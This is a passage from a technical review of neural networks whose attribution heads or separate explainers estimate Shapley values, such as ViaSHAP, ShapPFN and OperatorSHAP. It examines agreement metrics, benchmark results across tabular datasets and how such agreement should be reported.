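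R² can be calculated separately for each input and averaged, or calculated once on the pooled scores. Suppose the example model is also given an input with a = 10, b = 1 and c = 0. The Shapley values are 20, 1 and 0, and the head outputs exactly these. R² is 1 for this input and −8 for the original one, so the average is −3.5. Pooling all six scores gives an R² of 0.98, because the large value of 20 increases the variance in the denominator. Pooled R² therefore partly measures how well a head predicts which inputs and features generally have large attributions.

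Averages of per-instance scores can also hide failures. One ViaSHAP variant had a mean R² of 0.85 on the PC2 dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.61. Since R² cannot exceed 1, some instances must have scored far below the mean.

Rank measures give the order of negligible features as much weight as the order of important ones. For example, suppose the reference values are 5 and 3 for two features and range from 0.01 to 0.08 for eight others. A head that gets the first two right but reverses the order of the other eight has a cosine similarity and an R² above 0.999, but a Spearman correlation of −0.02. Sign agreement can also change when a tiny score crosses zero.

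Agreement scores depend on k and on the number of features, d. Two random rankings share on average k/d of their top k features. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 for a dataset with seven features, so random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, and no two rankings could score below 0.6. For news texts they used k = 11, about a quarter of the average text length, so chance feature agreement is about 0.25. Rank agreement between random rankings averages 1/d for any k, so it falls as the number of features grows. A larger k need not raise every score, since rank agreement on the seven-feature dataset fell as k increased.

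Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, compared six methods on sentence pairs and found that agreement generally rises as k approaches the number of words. Their measure takes every word that at least one method selects and averages the share of methods that select it. If all methods select k words, this simplifies to

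$$\text{agreement@}k=\frac{k}{\text{number of different words selected}}$$

Two methods that select no words in common therefore score 0.5, not 0. The team also let k vary by counting only words that score above the sentence average and higher than both neighbours. This selected 4.5 words on average for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. The approach suits text better than tables, because a table's columns have no natural neighbours.

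A classifier with ten classes has ten sets of attribution scores for each input, one per class. Averaging agreement over all ten gives the predicted class a tenth of the weight, though it is often the only class a user sees. Sena and Azevedo report one figure per dataset for each measure, but don't state how they combine classes or whether they pool instances for R².

The scores from an attribution head usually add up to a logit, the total before its conversion to a probability. Shapley values for the logit and for the probability can rank features differently. In the example model, b has the highest Shapley value if the output is a logit, but a ranks first for the probability, where the values for a, b and c are about 0.23, 0.21 and 0.06. The order changes because the sigmoid flattens out at high totals, which shrinks the contribution of the interaction between b and c. A head that matched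 the logit Shapley values exactly would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.5 with the probability ones. In ViaSHAP, training without the final conversion to a probability significantly improved agreement.

### The coalition check in OperatorSHAP

All these measures require reference values, which are slow to compute. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) also use a check that requires only the model. OperatorSHAP is a separate explainer for neural operators, networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations, such as those for heat or airflow. A neural operator accepts the same input on a coarse or a fine grid, so the number of features can vary between inputs. OperatorSHAP therefore outputs a density over space and sums it within each grid cell to get that cell's score. The team trains it with FastSHAP's loss on grids of different sizes, so a single explainer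 can handle both 64 and 1,024 cells.

For the check, they draw 10,000 coalitions with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. They run the model on each one and test how well the summed scores predict its output:

$$R^2_{\text{coal}}=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\bar v\bigr)^2}$$

Here v̄ is the average output over the sampled coalitions. The formula resembles ordinary R², but the data points are coalitions instead of features.

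In the example, the outputs for the six partial coalitions are 2, 1, 0, 3, 2 and 4. Their mean is 2, and their squared deviations from it add up to 10. The total squared error was 9 for the exact Shapley values and 18 for the head, so the coalition R² is only 0.1 for the Shapley values and −0.8 for the head. Because b and c interact, no scores with the correct total can give an R² above 0.1.

The numerator is the Shapley loss again, so the earlier equation for the loss also splits the coalition R² into two parts. For scores with the correct total and a large enough sample of coalitions,

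$$R^2_{\text{coal}}(\phi)=R^2_{\text{coal}}(\phi^*)-\frac{\lVert\phi-\phi^*\rVert^2}{2H_{d-1}\operatorname{Var}(v)}$$

where Var(v) is the variance of the coalition outputs. The first term is the highest possible score, which depends on the model's interactions, and the second is the deduction for errors in the scores. In the example, this gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

A low coalition R² therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are wrong. For a 64-cell model of shallow-water waves, OperatorSHAP had a median coalition R² of only 0.57, but its scores had a median Pearson correlation of 0.996 with the reference values.

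A high coalition R² can also hide large errors. The team tested RegressionMSR, a sampling method for estimating Shapley values, on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. With 1,024 cells and 2,048 model runs, its median coalition R² was 0.96, but its Pearson correlation with the reference was only 0.24. Its NRMSE was 1.36, worse than if every score had been zero.

This can happen because errors in individual cells largely cancel out in sums over many cells. Suppose a model adds up 1,024 equally important features. An explainer that gives half of them double the correct score and the other half zero has an NRMSE of 1, but its coalition R² is 0.9996.

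Like the Shapley loss, the coalition check is most useful for comparing explainers of the same model, but it can also expose problems with the reference values. If those values were exact and the totals correct, the coalition check and the NRMSE would rank explainers identically for any single input. In the shallow-water results for 1,024 cells, however, Integrated Gradients has a higher median coalition R² than RegressionMSR (0.98 against 0.95) but a worse median NRMSE (0.53 against 0.42). One possible cause is sampling error in the reference values, which also came from RegressionMSR, though with far more model runs.

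### What a report of agreement should contain

The main papers on attribution heads and OperatorSHAP report different details:

| | Alkhatib and colleagues | Sena and Azevedo | Stiller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Cosine, Spearman, and R² in some experiments | R², cosine, Spearman | Pearson, NRMSE, coalition R² |
| Summary over instances | Mean and standard deviation | One figure per dataset | Median and interquartile range |
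| Instances | Whole test set | 50 per dataset | Usually 30, with three output locations each |
| Reference values | Unbiased KernelSHAP, run until it converged | KernelSHAP with 150 background rows | Mostly RegressionMSR with 300,000 model runs |
| Absent features | Baseline replacement by default | Marginal expectation | Usually a baseline of zero |

To make an agreement score interpretable, a report should contain:

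- The value function, including the baseline or background data, and whether the scores explain a logit or a probability and for which class.
- The method behind the reference values and evidence that they have converged. With 1,024 cells and 2,048 model runs on Burgers' equation, KernelSHAP's estimates had a median NRMSE of 28, so even a perfect head would fail a comparison with them.
- At least one measure of size, such as NRMSE or R², and one of order. Top-k measures also need k, the number of features and the score expected by chance.
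- The spread of scores across individual predictions, including the worst cases, and a clear statement of any pooling over instances or classes.
- The score of an equal split on the same predictions, which shows how much of the agreement any head with the correct total would get for free.
- The coalition R² of both the head and the reference values, since the head's figure alone cannot separate its errors from the model's interactions.

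## How closely does a head trained on one dataset match its Shapley values?

Most of the evidence on ViaSHAP comes from the paper that introduced it, in which Alkhatib and colleagues trained it separately on 25 public classification datasets and compared its scores with reference Shapley values on the test examples. One type of network, trained without the usual conversion of the total to a probability, had a median R² of 0.93 across datasets, though R² was below 0.5 on two of them. With a different value function, R² was negative on 11 of the 14 datasets where the team tried it.

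### How the study worked

The datasets have 5 to 220 features, 2 to 100 classes and about 3,800 to 830,000 rows. The team trained four networks on each:

- The spline KAN is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for every connection between units where an ordinary network learns a single weight. It builds the curves from splines, which are polynomials joined end to end.
- The RBF KAN has the same layout but builds its curves from bell-shaped bumps called radial basis functions.
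- The MLP is an ordinary multilayer perceptron with layers of the same width as the KANs (64, 128 and 64 units).
- The wide MLP has enough extra units to match the spline KAN's number of parameters.

All four used ViaSHAP's defaults (a β of 10, 32 coalitions per example and baseline replacement). Alkhatib and colleagues picked β and the number of coalitions more or less at random and didn't tune them for individual datasets, so the results show how ViaSHAP performs with its default settings.

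The reference values come from running unbiased KernelSHAP on each trained ViaSHAP model, so the comparison tests whether a head's outputs match the Shapley values of its own network.

### Results with the default settings

| Network | Median cosine | Lowest cosine | Median Spearman | Lowest Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spline KAN | 0.89 | 0.47 (MC1) | 0.75 | 0.29 (Pollen) |
| RBF KAN | 0.90 | 0.24 (Indian Pines) | 0.79 | 0.06 (Indian Pines) |
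| MLP | 0.79 | 0.30 (Indian Pines) | 0.59 | 0.10 (Indian Pines) |
| Wide MLP | 0.88 | 0.33 (Indian Pines) | 0.72 | 0.18 (Indian Pines) |

The medians are fairly high, but every network has at least one dataset where the match is poor. The spline KAN's cosine similarity is above 0.9 on 12 of the 25 datasets and below 0.8 on five.

The choice of network can matter a lot on a single dataset, but no network is best on every dataset. On PC2, a dataset about software defects, the spline KAN has a cosine similarity of 0.53 and the RBF KAN has 0.91. On Indian Pines, the spline KAN has 0.80 and the RBF KAN has 0.24. Over all 25 datasets, the four networks did not differ significantly in cosine similarity, but the MLP had a significantly lower Spearman correlation than the other three.

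### Removing the link function

By default, ViaSHAP converts the sum of the scores to a probability with a link function, such as the sigmoid. Alkhatib and colleagues warn that the scores can then be on a different scale from the KernelSHAP references, so they calculate R² only for models without a link function. A low fidelity score for a default model may come from errors in the head, the mismatch in scale, or both.

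When the team trained the spline KAN without a link function, cosine similarity rose on 24 of the 25 datasets and Spearman correlation on 23. The median cosine similarity went from 0.89 to 0.98 and the median Spearman correlation from 0.75 to 0.92. The table lists the seven datasets with the lowest R² and four others for comparison:

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Cosine, default | Spearman, default | Cosine, no link | Spearman, no link | R², no link |
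|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Adult | 14 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Pollen | 5 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| PC2 | 36 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| MC1 | 38 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Bank32nh | 32 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Satellite | 36 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
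| Jannis | 54 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Helena | 27 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| First-order theorem proving | 51 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Indian Pines | 220 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

MC1 and PC2 improved most, from the worst cosine similarities in the default study to about 0.95, so ViaSHAP can probably handle these datasets. But removing the link function also changes what the network learns to output, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better scores and how much from a fairer reference.

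On Bank32nh, cosine similarity and R² are high without the link function, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.65. This pattern is expected when a head gets the large scores right but ranks the small ones in the wrong order.

The match also varies between predictions on the same dataset. On MC1, the mean R² is 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.33 across test examples. On Abalone, the standard deviation is 0.002, so the match is close for nearly every prediction.

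### What a ranking means on Pollen

None of the models in the study can predict the labels in Pollen. The spline KAN has an AUC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, and XGBoost, a leading decision-tree method, has 0.475. Yet with default settings, the spline KAN's scores have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the reference values and a Spearman correlation of 0.29.

Random rankings of five features have an average Spearman correlation of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On Pollen the standard deviation is 0.44, so the head's ranking nearly matches the Shapley ranking for some examples and is close to reversed for others.

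The combination of high cosine similarity and an average Spearman correlation of 0.29 fits better with five scores of similar size and the same sign than with one dominant feature. When the scores are similar, cosine similarity is high almost automatically, and small errors are enough to reorder the features. If one feature dominated, getting its score right would also be enough for a high cosine similarity, but the head would nearly always rank that feature correctly. The average Spearman correlation would then be about 0.5 even if the other four features were in random order.

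Without the link function, the Spearman correlation on Pollen is 0.96 but the AUC is 0.501, so the head's attributions closely match the Shapley values of a model that predicts about as well as chance. A model that has only fitted noise still responds more to some features than to others, and its Shapley values measure that response. Someone who took the top-ranked feature to be a good predictor of the label would be wrong, and could not detect the mistake from any agreement score.

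### The effect of β and other settings

Agreement improved as Alkhatib and colleagues raised β, until training broke down above about 200. The default of 10 is therefore probably too low for the best agreement, although training converges more slowly at higher values. A larger β can also improve agreement by weakening the interactions between features, as the simplified calculation with the example model showed, and the study does not separate this effect from an improvement in the scores.

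The number of coalitions mattered much less than β. One reason may be that training draws new coalitions on each pass over the data, so even one coalition per example adds up to many over a full run.

The team also trained models with and without an explicit efficiency constraint. The median R² was 0.93 with the constraint and 0.96 without it, but neither AUC nor any of the three agreement measures differed significantly.

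### The cost in accuracy

With default settings, the spline KAN had the best average AUC rank of the seven methods in the study. It was significantly better than both MLPs, but its lead over XGBoost and random forests was not statistically significant. The tree methods were clearly ahead on some datasets. On Electricity, for example, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.973 and the spline KAN 0.930.

The default version of ViaSHAP lost at most 0.012 in AUC compared with an identical network trained without the Shapley loss, and that loss was on Abalone. Its largest gain was on PC2, where it had an AUC of 0.827 and the ordinary network had 0.458, which is worse than chance. This gap probably reflects a failed training run more than a general benefit of the Shapley loss.

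These accuracy results are for the default version, which uses a link function, but agreement was better without one. Removing the link lowered AUC on 14 datasets, raised it by at most 0.013 on 9 and left it unchanged on 2. The largest drops were from 0.827 to 0.659 on PC2, from 0.996 to 0.944 on Satellite and from 0.732 to 0.686 on JM1. Alkhatib and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but conclude that the link function has no significant influence in general.

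Comparing ViaSHAP without a link function to the ordinary network gives a fairer estimate of how much AUC is lost. ViaSHAP then has the higher AUC on 14 datasets and the lower on 10, with its largest losses on Satellite (0.043) and JM1 (0.039). Close agreement with Shapley values therefore lowers AUC little or not at all on most of these datasets, but the loss is larger on some.

### Why Indian Pines and theorem proving stay low

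In Indian Pines, a model identifies land cover from 220 bands of light in an aerial image. In first-order theorem proving, it chooses a strategy for an automated theorem prover. R² is only 0.33 on Indian Pines and 0.43 on theorem proving, even without a link function. Indian Pines is also the only dataset where removing the link function lowered the cosine similarity.

The four datasets with the lowest R² all have more than two classes, and three of them have more features than any other dataset in the study. A ViaSHAP head outputs one score per feature for each class, which comes to 1,760 scores per example for Indian Pines and 2,700 for Helena. The two datasets with the lowest R² also have few training examples, 5,852 and 3,915. No single one of these factors determines R². Higgs, with 28 features and two classes, has an R² of 0.98, and a dataset of particle jets with five classes and 749,075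 training examples has an R² of 0.998.

The number of features also changes how strongly the Shapley loss punishes errors. Suppose that an output of 1 splits equally among d features, and that the head's error vector is as long as the vector of correct scores, which is an NRMSE of 1. The squared distance is then 1/d. By the earlier equation, this error adds

$$\frac{1}{2d\,H_{d-1}}$$

to the Shapley loss. That is about 0.018 for 10 features and 0.0004 for 220. The relative error is the same, but the penalty is 46 times smaller. With β fixed at 10, training on a dataset like Indian Pines therefore has much less reason to correct the scores.

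If this is the problem, a larger β should help, and the paper reports that it does on first-order theorem proving. On five of the six datasets for which the paper shows training curves, the weighted Shapley loss soon fell below the classification loss. On theorem proving, it stayed throughout training at a level that depended on β.

Adding the learned constant also raised R² on theorem proving from 0.43 to 0.61, but AUC fell from 0.810 to 0.761. On Indian Pines, the constant lowered R² to 0.27.

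The paper's formula sums the Shapley loss over all classes, but its algorithm seems to calculate the loss only for each example's correct class. If the code follows the algorithm, the Shapley loss corrects a class's scores only on examples of that class. This may be a further problem, though the good results on particle jets suggest that it would not be serious with enough data.

### The failure with marginal expectation

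Baseline replacement can produce unrealistic inputs, so many users prefer marginal expectation, which averages over real values of the absent features. Alkhatib and colleagues tried this with the spline KAN on 14 datasets, using 128 background rows and no link function. They compared the scores with KernelSHAP references that also used marginal expectation.

| Dataset | Cosine, marginal | Spearman, marginal | R², marginal | R², baseline |
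|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 16H | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Bank32nh | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Mozilla4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.9996 |
| Telco Customer Churn | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.16 | 0.94 |
| Helena | 0.29 | −0.01 | −0.22 | 0.68 |
| Microaggregation2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | −0.24 | 0.93 |
| Indian Pines | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.26 | 0.33 |
| Adult | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.78 | 0.95 |
| JM1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | −0.81 | 0.90 |
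| MC1 | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.84 | 0.87 |
| Ada Prior | 0.33 | 0.53 | −0.87 | 0.90 |
| Elevators | 0.50 | 0.56 | −1.50 | 0.99 |
| Phonemes | 0.35 | 0.85 | −8.20 | 0.98 |
| Abalone | 0.10 | 0.70 | −14.28 | 0.999 |

On 11 of the 14 datasets, an equal split of the total would have been closer to the reference values than the head's scores were. Accuracy also fell, with AUC dropping from 0.936 to 0.875 on Elevators and from 0.898 to 0.833 on Ada Prior.

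A likely cause is that ViaSHAP's scores can equal the Shapley values only if the output with no features present is zero. With baseline replacement, that output is the prediction for a single artificial input, and the network can learn to output zero there while still predicting well elsewhere. With marginal expectation, it is the average prediction over real rows. That average can't be zero when there is no link function, because the paper's loss then takes the logarithm of the summed scores, which requires every prediction to be positive.

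Training then has to compromise between good predictions and scores with the right total. If the average output is 0.5, for example, each of Abalone's eight scores will be 0.0625 too high, even if the head is otherwise perfect. Such a shift would explain why Abalone and Phonemes have a fairly high Spearman correlation but a very low R². If this were the only error on Abalone, an R² of −14.28 would mean the shift was about four times the standard deviation of the reference values.

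A shift cannot explain why the order is also lost on Helena, Indian Pines and Microaggregation2, where the Spearman correlation is between −0.01 and 0.18. These are the only three of the 14 datasets with more than two classes, so the cause may be a more severe form of the problem seen on Indian Pines under baseline replacement.

Marginal expectation can work with a similar loss. Sena and Azevedo used it to train ShapPFN, whose scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with KernelSHAP's. ShapPFN adds a base term to the sum of its scores, so the average prediction doesn't have to be zero. ShapPFN also worked with as few as two background rows, so it's unlikely that 128 were too few for ViaSHAP.

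But ShapPFN differs from ViaSHAP in other ways, including the weight it gives the Shapley loss, which is 1 rather than 10. In ShapPFN's tuning runs, a weight of 10 lowered AUC from 0.829 to 0.798 without improving the cosine similarity. Alkhatib and colleagues tested their own constant only with baseline replacement. Training ViaSHAP with both the constant and marginal expectation would show whether the missing constant was the cause.

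### FastSHAP on the same models

Alkhatib and colleagues compared ViaSHAP with a separate explainer, FastSHAP. They froze each trained spline KAN that had no link function and trained FastSHAP to explain it. ViaSHAP's scores had a higher R² than FastSHAP's on 21 of the 25 datasets, and the overall difference was significant on all three measures.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | R², ViaSHAP | R², FastSHAP |
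|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Prior | 2,737 | 14 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Satellite | 2,805 | 36 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| PC2 | 3,353 | 36 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| MC1 | 7,478 | 38 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Indian Pines | 5,852 | 220 | 0.33 | −0.62 |
| JM1 | 8,708 | 21 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Microaggregation2 | 12,800 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Jannis | 53,588 | 54 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Higgs | 88,245 | 28 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first five rows show ViaSHAP's biggest leads, and the last four show the only datasets where FastSHAP did better. FastSHAP fell furthest behind on small datasets with at least 14 features, and it beat ViaSHAP only on datasets with more than 8,000 training examples. With enough data, a separate explainer can apparently match a built-in head. On MC1, FastSHAP's R² has a standard deviation of almost 10, so a few very bad explanations may account for much of its low average.

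FastSHAP also did poorly on Indian Pines and theorem proving, where its R² was 0.37, so ViaSHAP's poor results on these two datasets can't come only from learning predictions and scores at the same time.

The comparison favours ViaSHAP in one respect, because FastSHAP was used to explain networks trained with the Shapley loss together with their own heads. The study does not test FastSHAP on ordinary networks, so it can't show which approach gives better explanations when the user can choose both the model and the explainer. Both methods ran with their default settings, except that ViaSHAP had no link function.

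### How reliable the figures are

The reference values are themselves estimates, but for 13 of the 25 datasets, researchers could check them against exact values on a sample of test examples. Each of these datasets has at most 20 features, so each example has at most about a million coalitions, and with baseline replacement each coalition takes only one run of a small network.

For wider datasets this is impossible, and part of the gap on Indian Pines could come from noise in the reference values. *Verified SHAP* (2026) partly addresses this problem by computing guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a neural network's Shapley values, potentially without going through every coalition. Its exact results can be used to check estimators on larger problems than before.

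The paper's tables also contain some inconsistencies. Pollen's default Spearman correlation is 0.29 in one table and 0.37 in another. The R² for Satellite without a link function is 0.81 in one place and 0.87 in another. Fars, a dataset of traffic accidents, also has two different R² values, one of them in a row that nearly duplicates another dataset's row. The counts and rounded medians given above for models without a link function are the same with either set of Fars figures. In the default results, the MLP has identical means and standard deviations on Helena and Microaggregation2 for both measures, which is probably a copying error. None of this changes the overall pattern, but small differences between individual entries are weak evidence.

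No other group seems to have published a rerun of the 25-dataset study. The closest work is ShapPFN, in which another group used a similar loss and got scores that closely matched Shapley values, but with a different network, value function and training procedure.

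## Does the match hold when one pretrained model serves many datasets?

ViaSHAP needs a new training run for every dataset. ShapPFN (Sena and Azevedo) is pretrained once and then outputs predictions and attribution scores for new tables without further training. On 14 small tables, none with more than ten features, its scores had an average R² of 0.963 with KernelSHAP's.

### How a tabular foundation model makes predictions

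ShapPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network that learns from a huge number of tables how to make predictions on new ones. The best-known example is TabPFN. In pretraining, the network receives synthetic tables in which only some rows have labels, and it learns to predict the missing labels.

To use the network on a new dataset, the user gives it the labelled rows, called the context, together with the rows to predict. The network's parameters stay the same. *Explaining TabPFN*, a tutorial for the Shapley value library shapiq, therefore describes fitting as just storing the training data.

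This means training takes almost no computation, but predictions are slow because the network has to process the context as well. Post-hoc explanations need many predictions, so they take a long time. *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* gives the example of permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and records how much accuracy drops. This took 104 seconds on a laptop for a dataset of only 1,000 rows.

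### ShapPFN's constant and scores

ShapPFN builds on nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of TabPFN. Its three layers pass information between the features of each row and then between rows. Two decoders turn the result into a prediction:

- The base decoder computes a constant, b, from the labels in the context. Every row to be predicted gets the same constant.
- The score decoder computes a score for each feature in a row, with a separate score for each class.

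The prediction, a logit, is the constant plus the sum of the scores.

The Shapley loss works much as in ViaSHAP, but with marginal expectation. For each coalition, training fills in the absent features with values from K randomly chosen rows, runs the network on the K filled-in copies and averages the outputs. It then compares this average with the constant plus the scores of the features that are present:

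$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shapley}}=\frac1m\sum_{S}w(S)\Bigl(b+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f(x^{S,k})\Bigr)^2$$

Here m is the number of sampled coalitions, w is the Shapley kernel and x^{S,k} is the k-th filled-in copy. In tuning, four coalitions were enough, and eight did not improve agreement.

Sena and Azevedo pretrained the network on 256,000 synthetic datasets, each with two classes, two to five features and at most 200 rows. Because of the extra runs for the Shapley loss, pretraining took 3,000 seconds, about 12 times as long as the 250 seconds for nanoTabPFN.

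### What the Shapley loss adds

To measure agreement, Sena and Azevedo explained 50 rows from each of the 14 datasets and compared the model's scores with those from KernelSHAP, run with 150 background rows. They also pretrained a second model with the same architecture but with the Shapley loss weight set to zero. The second model's scores and the constant still add up to the prediction, but nothing in training pushes the scores towards Shapley values.

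| Dataset | Features | R², with loss | R², without | Spearman, with loss | Spearman, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 4 | 0.980 | 0.367 | 0.987 | 0.859 |
| Banknote authentication | 4 | 0.965 | 0.596 | 0.924 | 0.819 |
| Blood transfusion | 4 | 0.939 | −0.826 | 0.970 | 0.607 |
| Dental health (DMFT) | 4 | 0.971 | −0.462 | 0.982 | 0.833 |
| Phoneme | 5 | 0.965 | 0.228 | 0.968 | 0.785 |
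| Wilt | 5 | 0.952 | −0.024 | 0.965 | 0.447 |
| Car evaluation | 6 | 0.956 | 0.210 | 0.893 | 0.675 |
| Jungle chess | 6 | 0.980 | 0.459 | 0.986 | 0.773 |
| Digits (shape features) | 6 | 0.964 | 0.119 | 0.980 | 0.838 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.984 | 0.324 | 0.959 | 0.745 |
| Electricity | 8 | 0.975 | 0.679 | 0.975 | 0.794 |
| Contraceptive choice | 9 | 0.970 | 0.436 | 0.965 | 0.695 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 0.958 | 0.270 | 0.848 | 0.271 |
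| Liver patients | 10 | 0.919 | 0.126 | 0.960 | 0.474 |
| **Average** | | **0.963** | **0.179** | **0.954** | **0.687** |

The feature counts leave out the target column, which the paper's own counts seem to include.

With the Shapley loss, R² is above 0.9 on every dataset. Without it, R² exceeds 0.5 on only two datasets and is negative on three, and the average cosine similarity falls from 0.987 to 0.750. Both versions share the same architecture and produce attributions that add up to the prediction, so this is the clearest evidence so far that adding up is not enough to make attributions match Shapley values.

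The version without the loss still ranks features fairly well on many datasets, probably because the architecture computes each feature's score from the part of the network that represents that feature.

The improvement may come only partly from better scores, because the Shapley loss can also weaken the model's interactions. Without the loss, the network also never runs on filled-in rows during pretraining, so its outputs on them may be erratic. The ablation does not separate these effects.

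Tuning on the test datasets is a smaller concern. Sena and Azevedo used eight datasets for tuning, all of them among the 14, although the paper's table of agreement results lists two of the eight as evaluation-only. The six datasets not used for tuning have an average R² of 0.970, slightly higher than the 0.957 for the tuning datasets.

ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds per dataset on average, and KernelSHAP took 610 seconds. Three datasets accounted for almost 90% of KernelSHAP's total time, and its median was about 114 seconds. ShapPFN's speedup over KernelSHAP ranged from 88-fold to about 50,000-fold.

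### The effect on accuracy

Sena and Azevedo measured accuracy on 45 datasets, including the 14 above. The average ROC-AUC was:

| Model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.872 |
| Random forest | 0.851 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.848 |
| ShapPFN with the Shapley loss | 0.848 |
| ShapPFN without the Shapley loss | 0.837 |

The attribution head on its own therefore lowers the average by 0.011, and adding the Shapley loss brings it back to nanoTabPFN's level. Results on individual datasets vary more. On Wilt, nanoTabPFN scored 0.927 and ShapPFN 0.852, while on a dataset of DNA sequences ShapPFN scored higher, with 0.981 to nanoTabPFN's 0.965.

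These results probably apply only to small samples of labelled rows. Random forests scored 0.843 on Electricity and 0.850 on Phoneme here, compared with 0.970 and 0.965 in the ViaSHAP study. The most likely explanation is that Sena and Azevedo gave every model only a small part of each large dataset, though they do not say so.

Too much weight on the Shapley loss hurts both accuracy and agreement. In the tuning runs, raising the weight from 1 to 50 lowered ROC-AUC from 0.829 to 0.777 and cosine similarity from 0.979 to 0.890.

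ViaSHAP tolerated much larger weights than ShapPFN, and the difference is even bigger when the weights are put on the same scale. ViaSHAP uses the Shapley kernel as a sampling probability, so the kernel weights average out to 1. ShapPFN multiplies each squared gap by the kernel value itself. If all partial coalitions are equally likely, this value averages 0.5 with two features and 0.11 with five. A weight of 50 in ShapPFN is therefore roughly equivalent to a β between 6 and 25 in ViaSHAP, where agreement kept improving until β was about 200.

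### Tables with more features

Pretraining covered only two to five features, but the scores remain accurate on wider tables, at least up to ten features. The average R² is 0.963 on the eight datasets with more than five features and 0.962 on the six with four or five. The ranking is less reliable on some of the wider datasets, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85 on Tic-tac-toe and 0.89 on Car evaluation.

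Sena and Azevedo left wider tables out of the agreement test because KernelSHAP would have taken too long. As a result, 31 of the 45 datasets, including some with more than 70 features, have accuracy results but no agreement results. One is first-order theorem proving, where ViaSHAP's R² was only 0.43. ShapPFN's accuracy on these datasets gives no information about its attribution scores, because the version without the Shapley loss also predicts fairly well.

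A partial test would be possible without KernelSHAP. OperatorSHAP's coalition check needs only sampled coalitions, and it could at least compare ShapPFN's scores with an equal split on wide tables.

### Why marginal expectation works for ShapPFN

ViaSHAP failed when it used marginal expectation. On Phoneme, the only dataset in both tests, its R² was −8.20, while ShapPFN's was 0.965. Phoneme has only five features, so having too many features can't be why ViaSHAP failed on it.

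The marginal Shapley values should not be much harder to learn either. They are the average of the baseline Shapley values over many baselines, as Chen and colleagues point out, and ViaSHAP learned the values for a single baseline well on most datasets.

One plausible explanation is that ShapPFN adds a constant to the sum of its scores, which ViaSHAP's default version does not do. If the constant equals the average prediction, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and that average. Shapley values divide up this same difference, according to Prior Labs' *Interpretability*, a documentation page for TabPFN.

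This is an inference, because Sena and Azevedo did not test ShapPFN without the constant. Using logits could have the same effect, because logits, unlike ViaSHAP's outputs in that test, can be negative and so could average zero without a constant. Pretraining ShapPFN without its base decoder would show whether the constant is necessary.

The constant also creates a possible source of error. ShapPFN's loss uses only coalitions with at least one feature present and one absent, so it never directly compares the constant with the average prediction, v(∅). For a given constant b, the scores with the lowest loss are

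$$\phi_i=\phi_i^*+\frac{v(\varnothing)-b}{d}$$

where φ\* are the Shapley values. If the constant is too low, every score is too high by the same amount.

In the three-feature example, v(∅) is 0 and the Shapley values are 2, 2.5 and 1.5. If the constant b could be chosen freely for this one input, the loss would be lowest at b = −1.8, with scores of 2.6, 3.1 and 2.1. These wrong scores would have a total squared error of 3.6, compared with 9 for the exact Shapley values and the correct constant.

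ShapPFN largely avoids this by using the same constant for every row it predicts in a dataset. When the features are independent, the errors that would pull the constant up or down cancel out on average, so the best shared constant is the average prediction. When the features are correlated, the best constant can differ somewhat from that average. The high R² values suggest that any such difference is small on the 14 datasets.

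### ExplainerPFN and models that nobody can run

ShapPFN explains its own predictions, while *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) tries to explain those of a model that is unavailable, such as a company's private credit-scoring system. ExplainerPFN receives only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. It has no attribution head, because its scores explain another model's predictions and are not used to make any.

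ExplainerPFN learns from synthetic examples to predict Shapley values from a model's inputs and predictions. To create each example, Fonseca and Stoyanovich generate a table from a random network of causes and effects, train a small neural network on it and calculate the neural network's Shapley values. For a new table, ExplainerPFN estimates the Shapley values and then adjusts them so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

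The team tested ExplainerPFN on 11 datasets with four to ten features, explaining a random forest and a neural network on each. For comparison, they gave TabPFN between two and ten examples of the model's real Shapley values and had it predict the rest. The average Pearson correlations with the exact values were:

| Method | Shapley examples | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainerPFN | 0 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
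| TabPFN | 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
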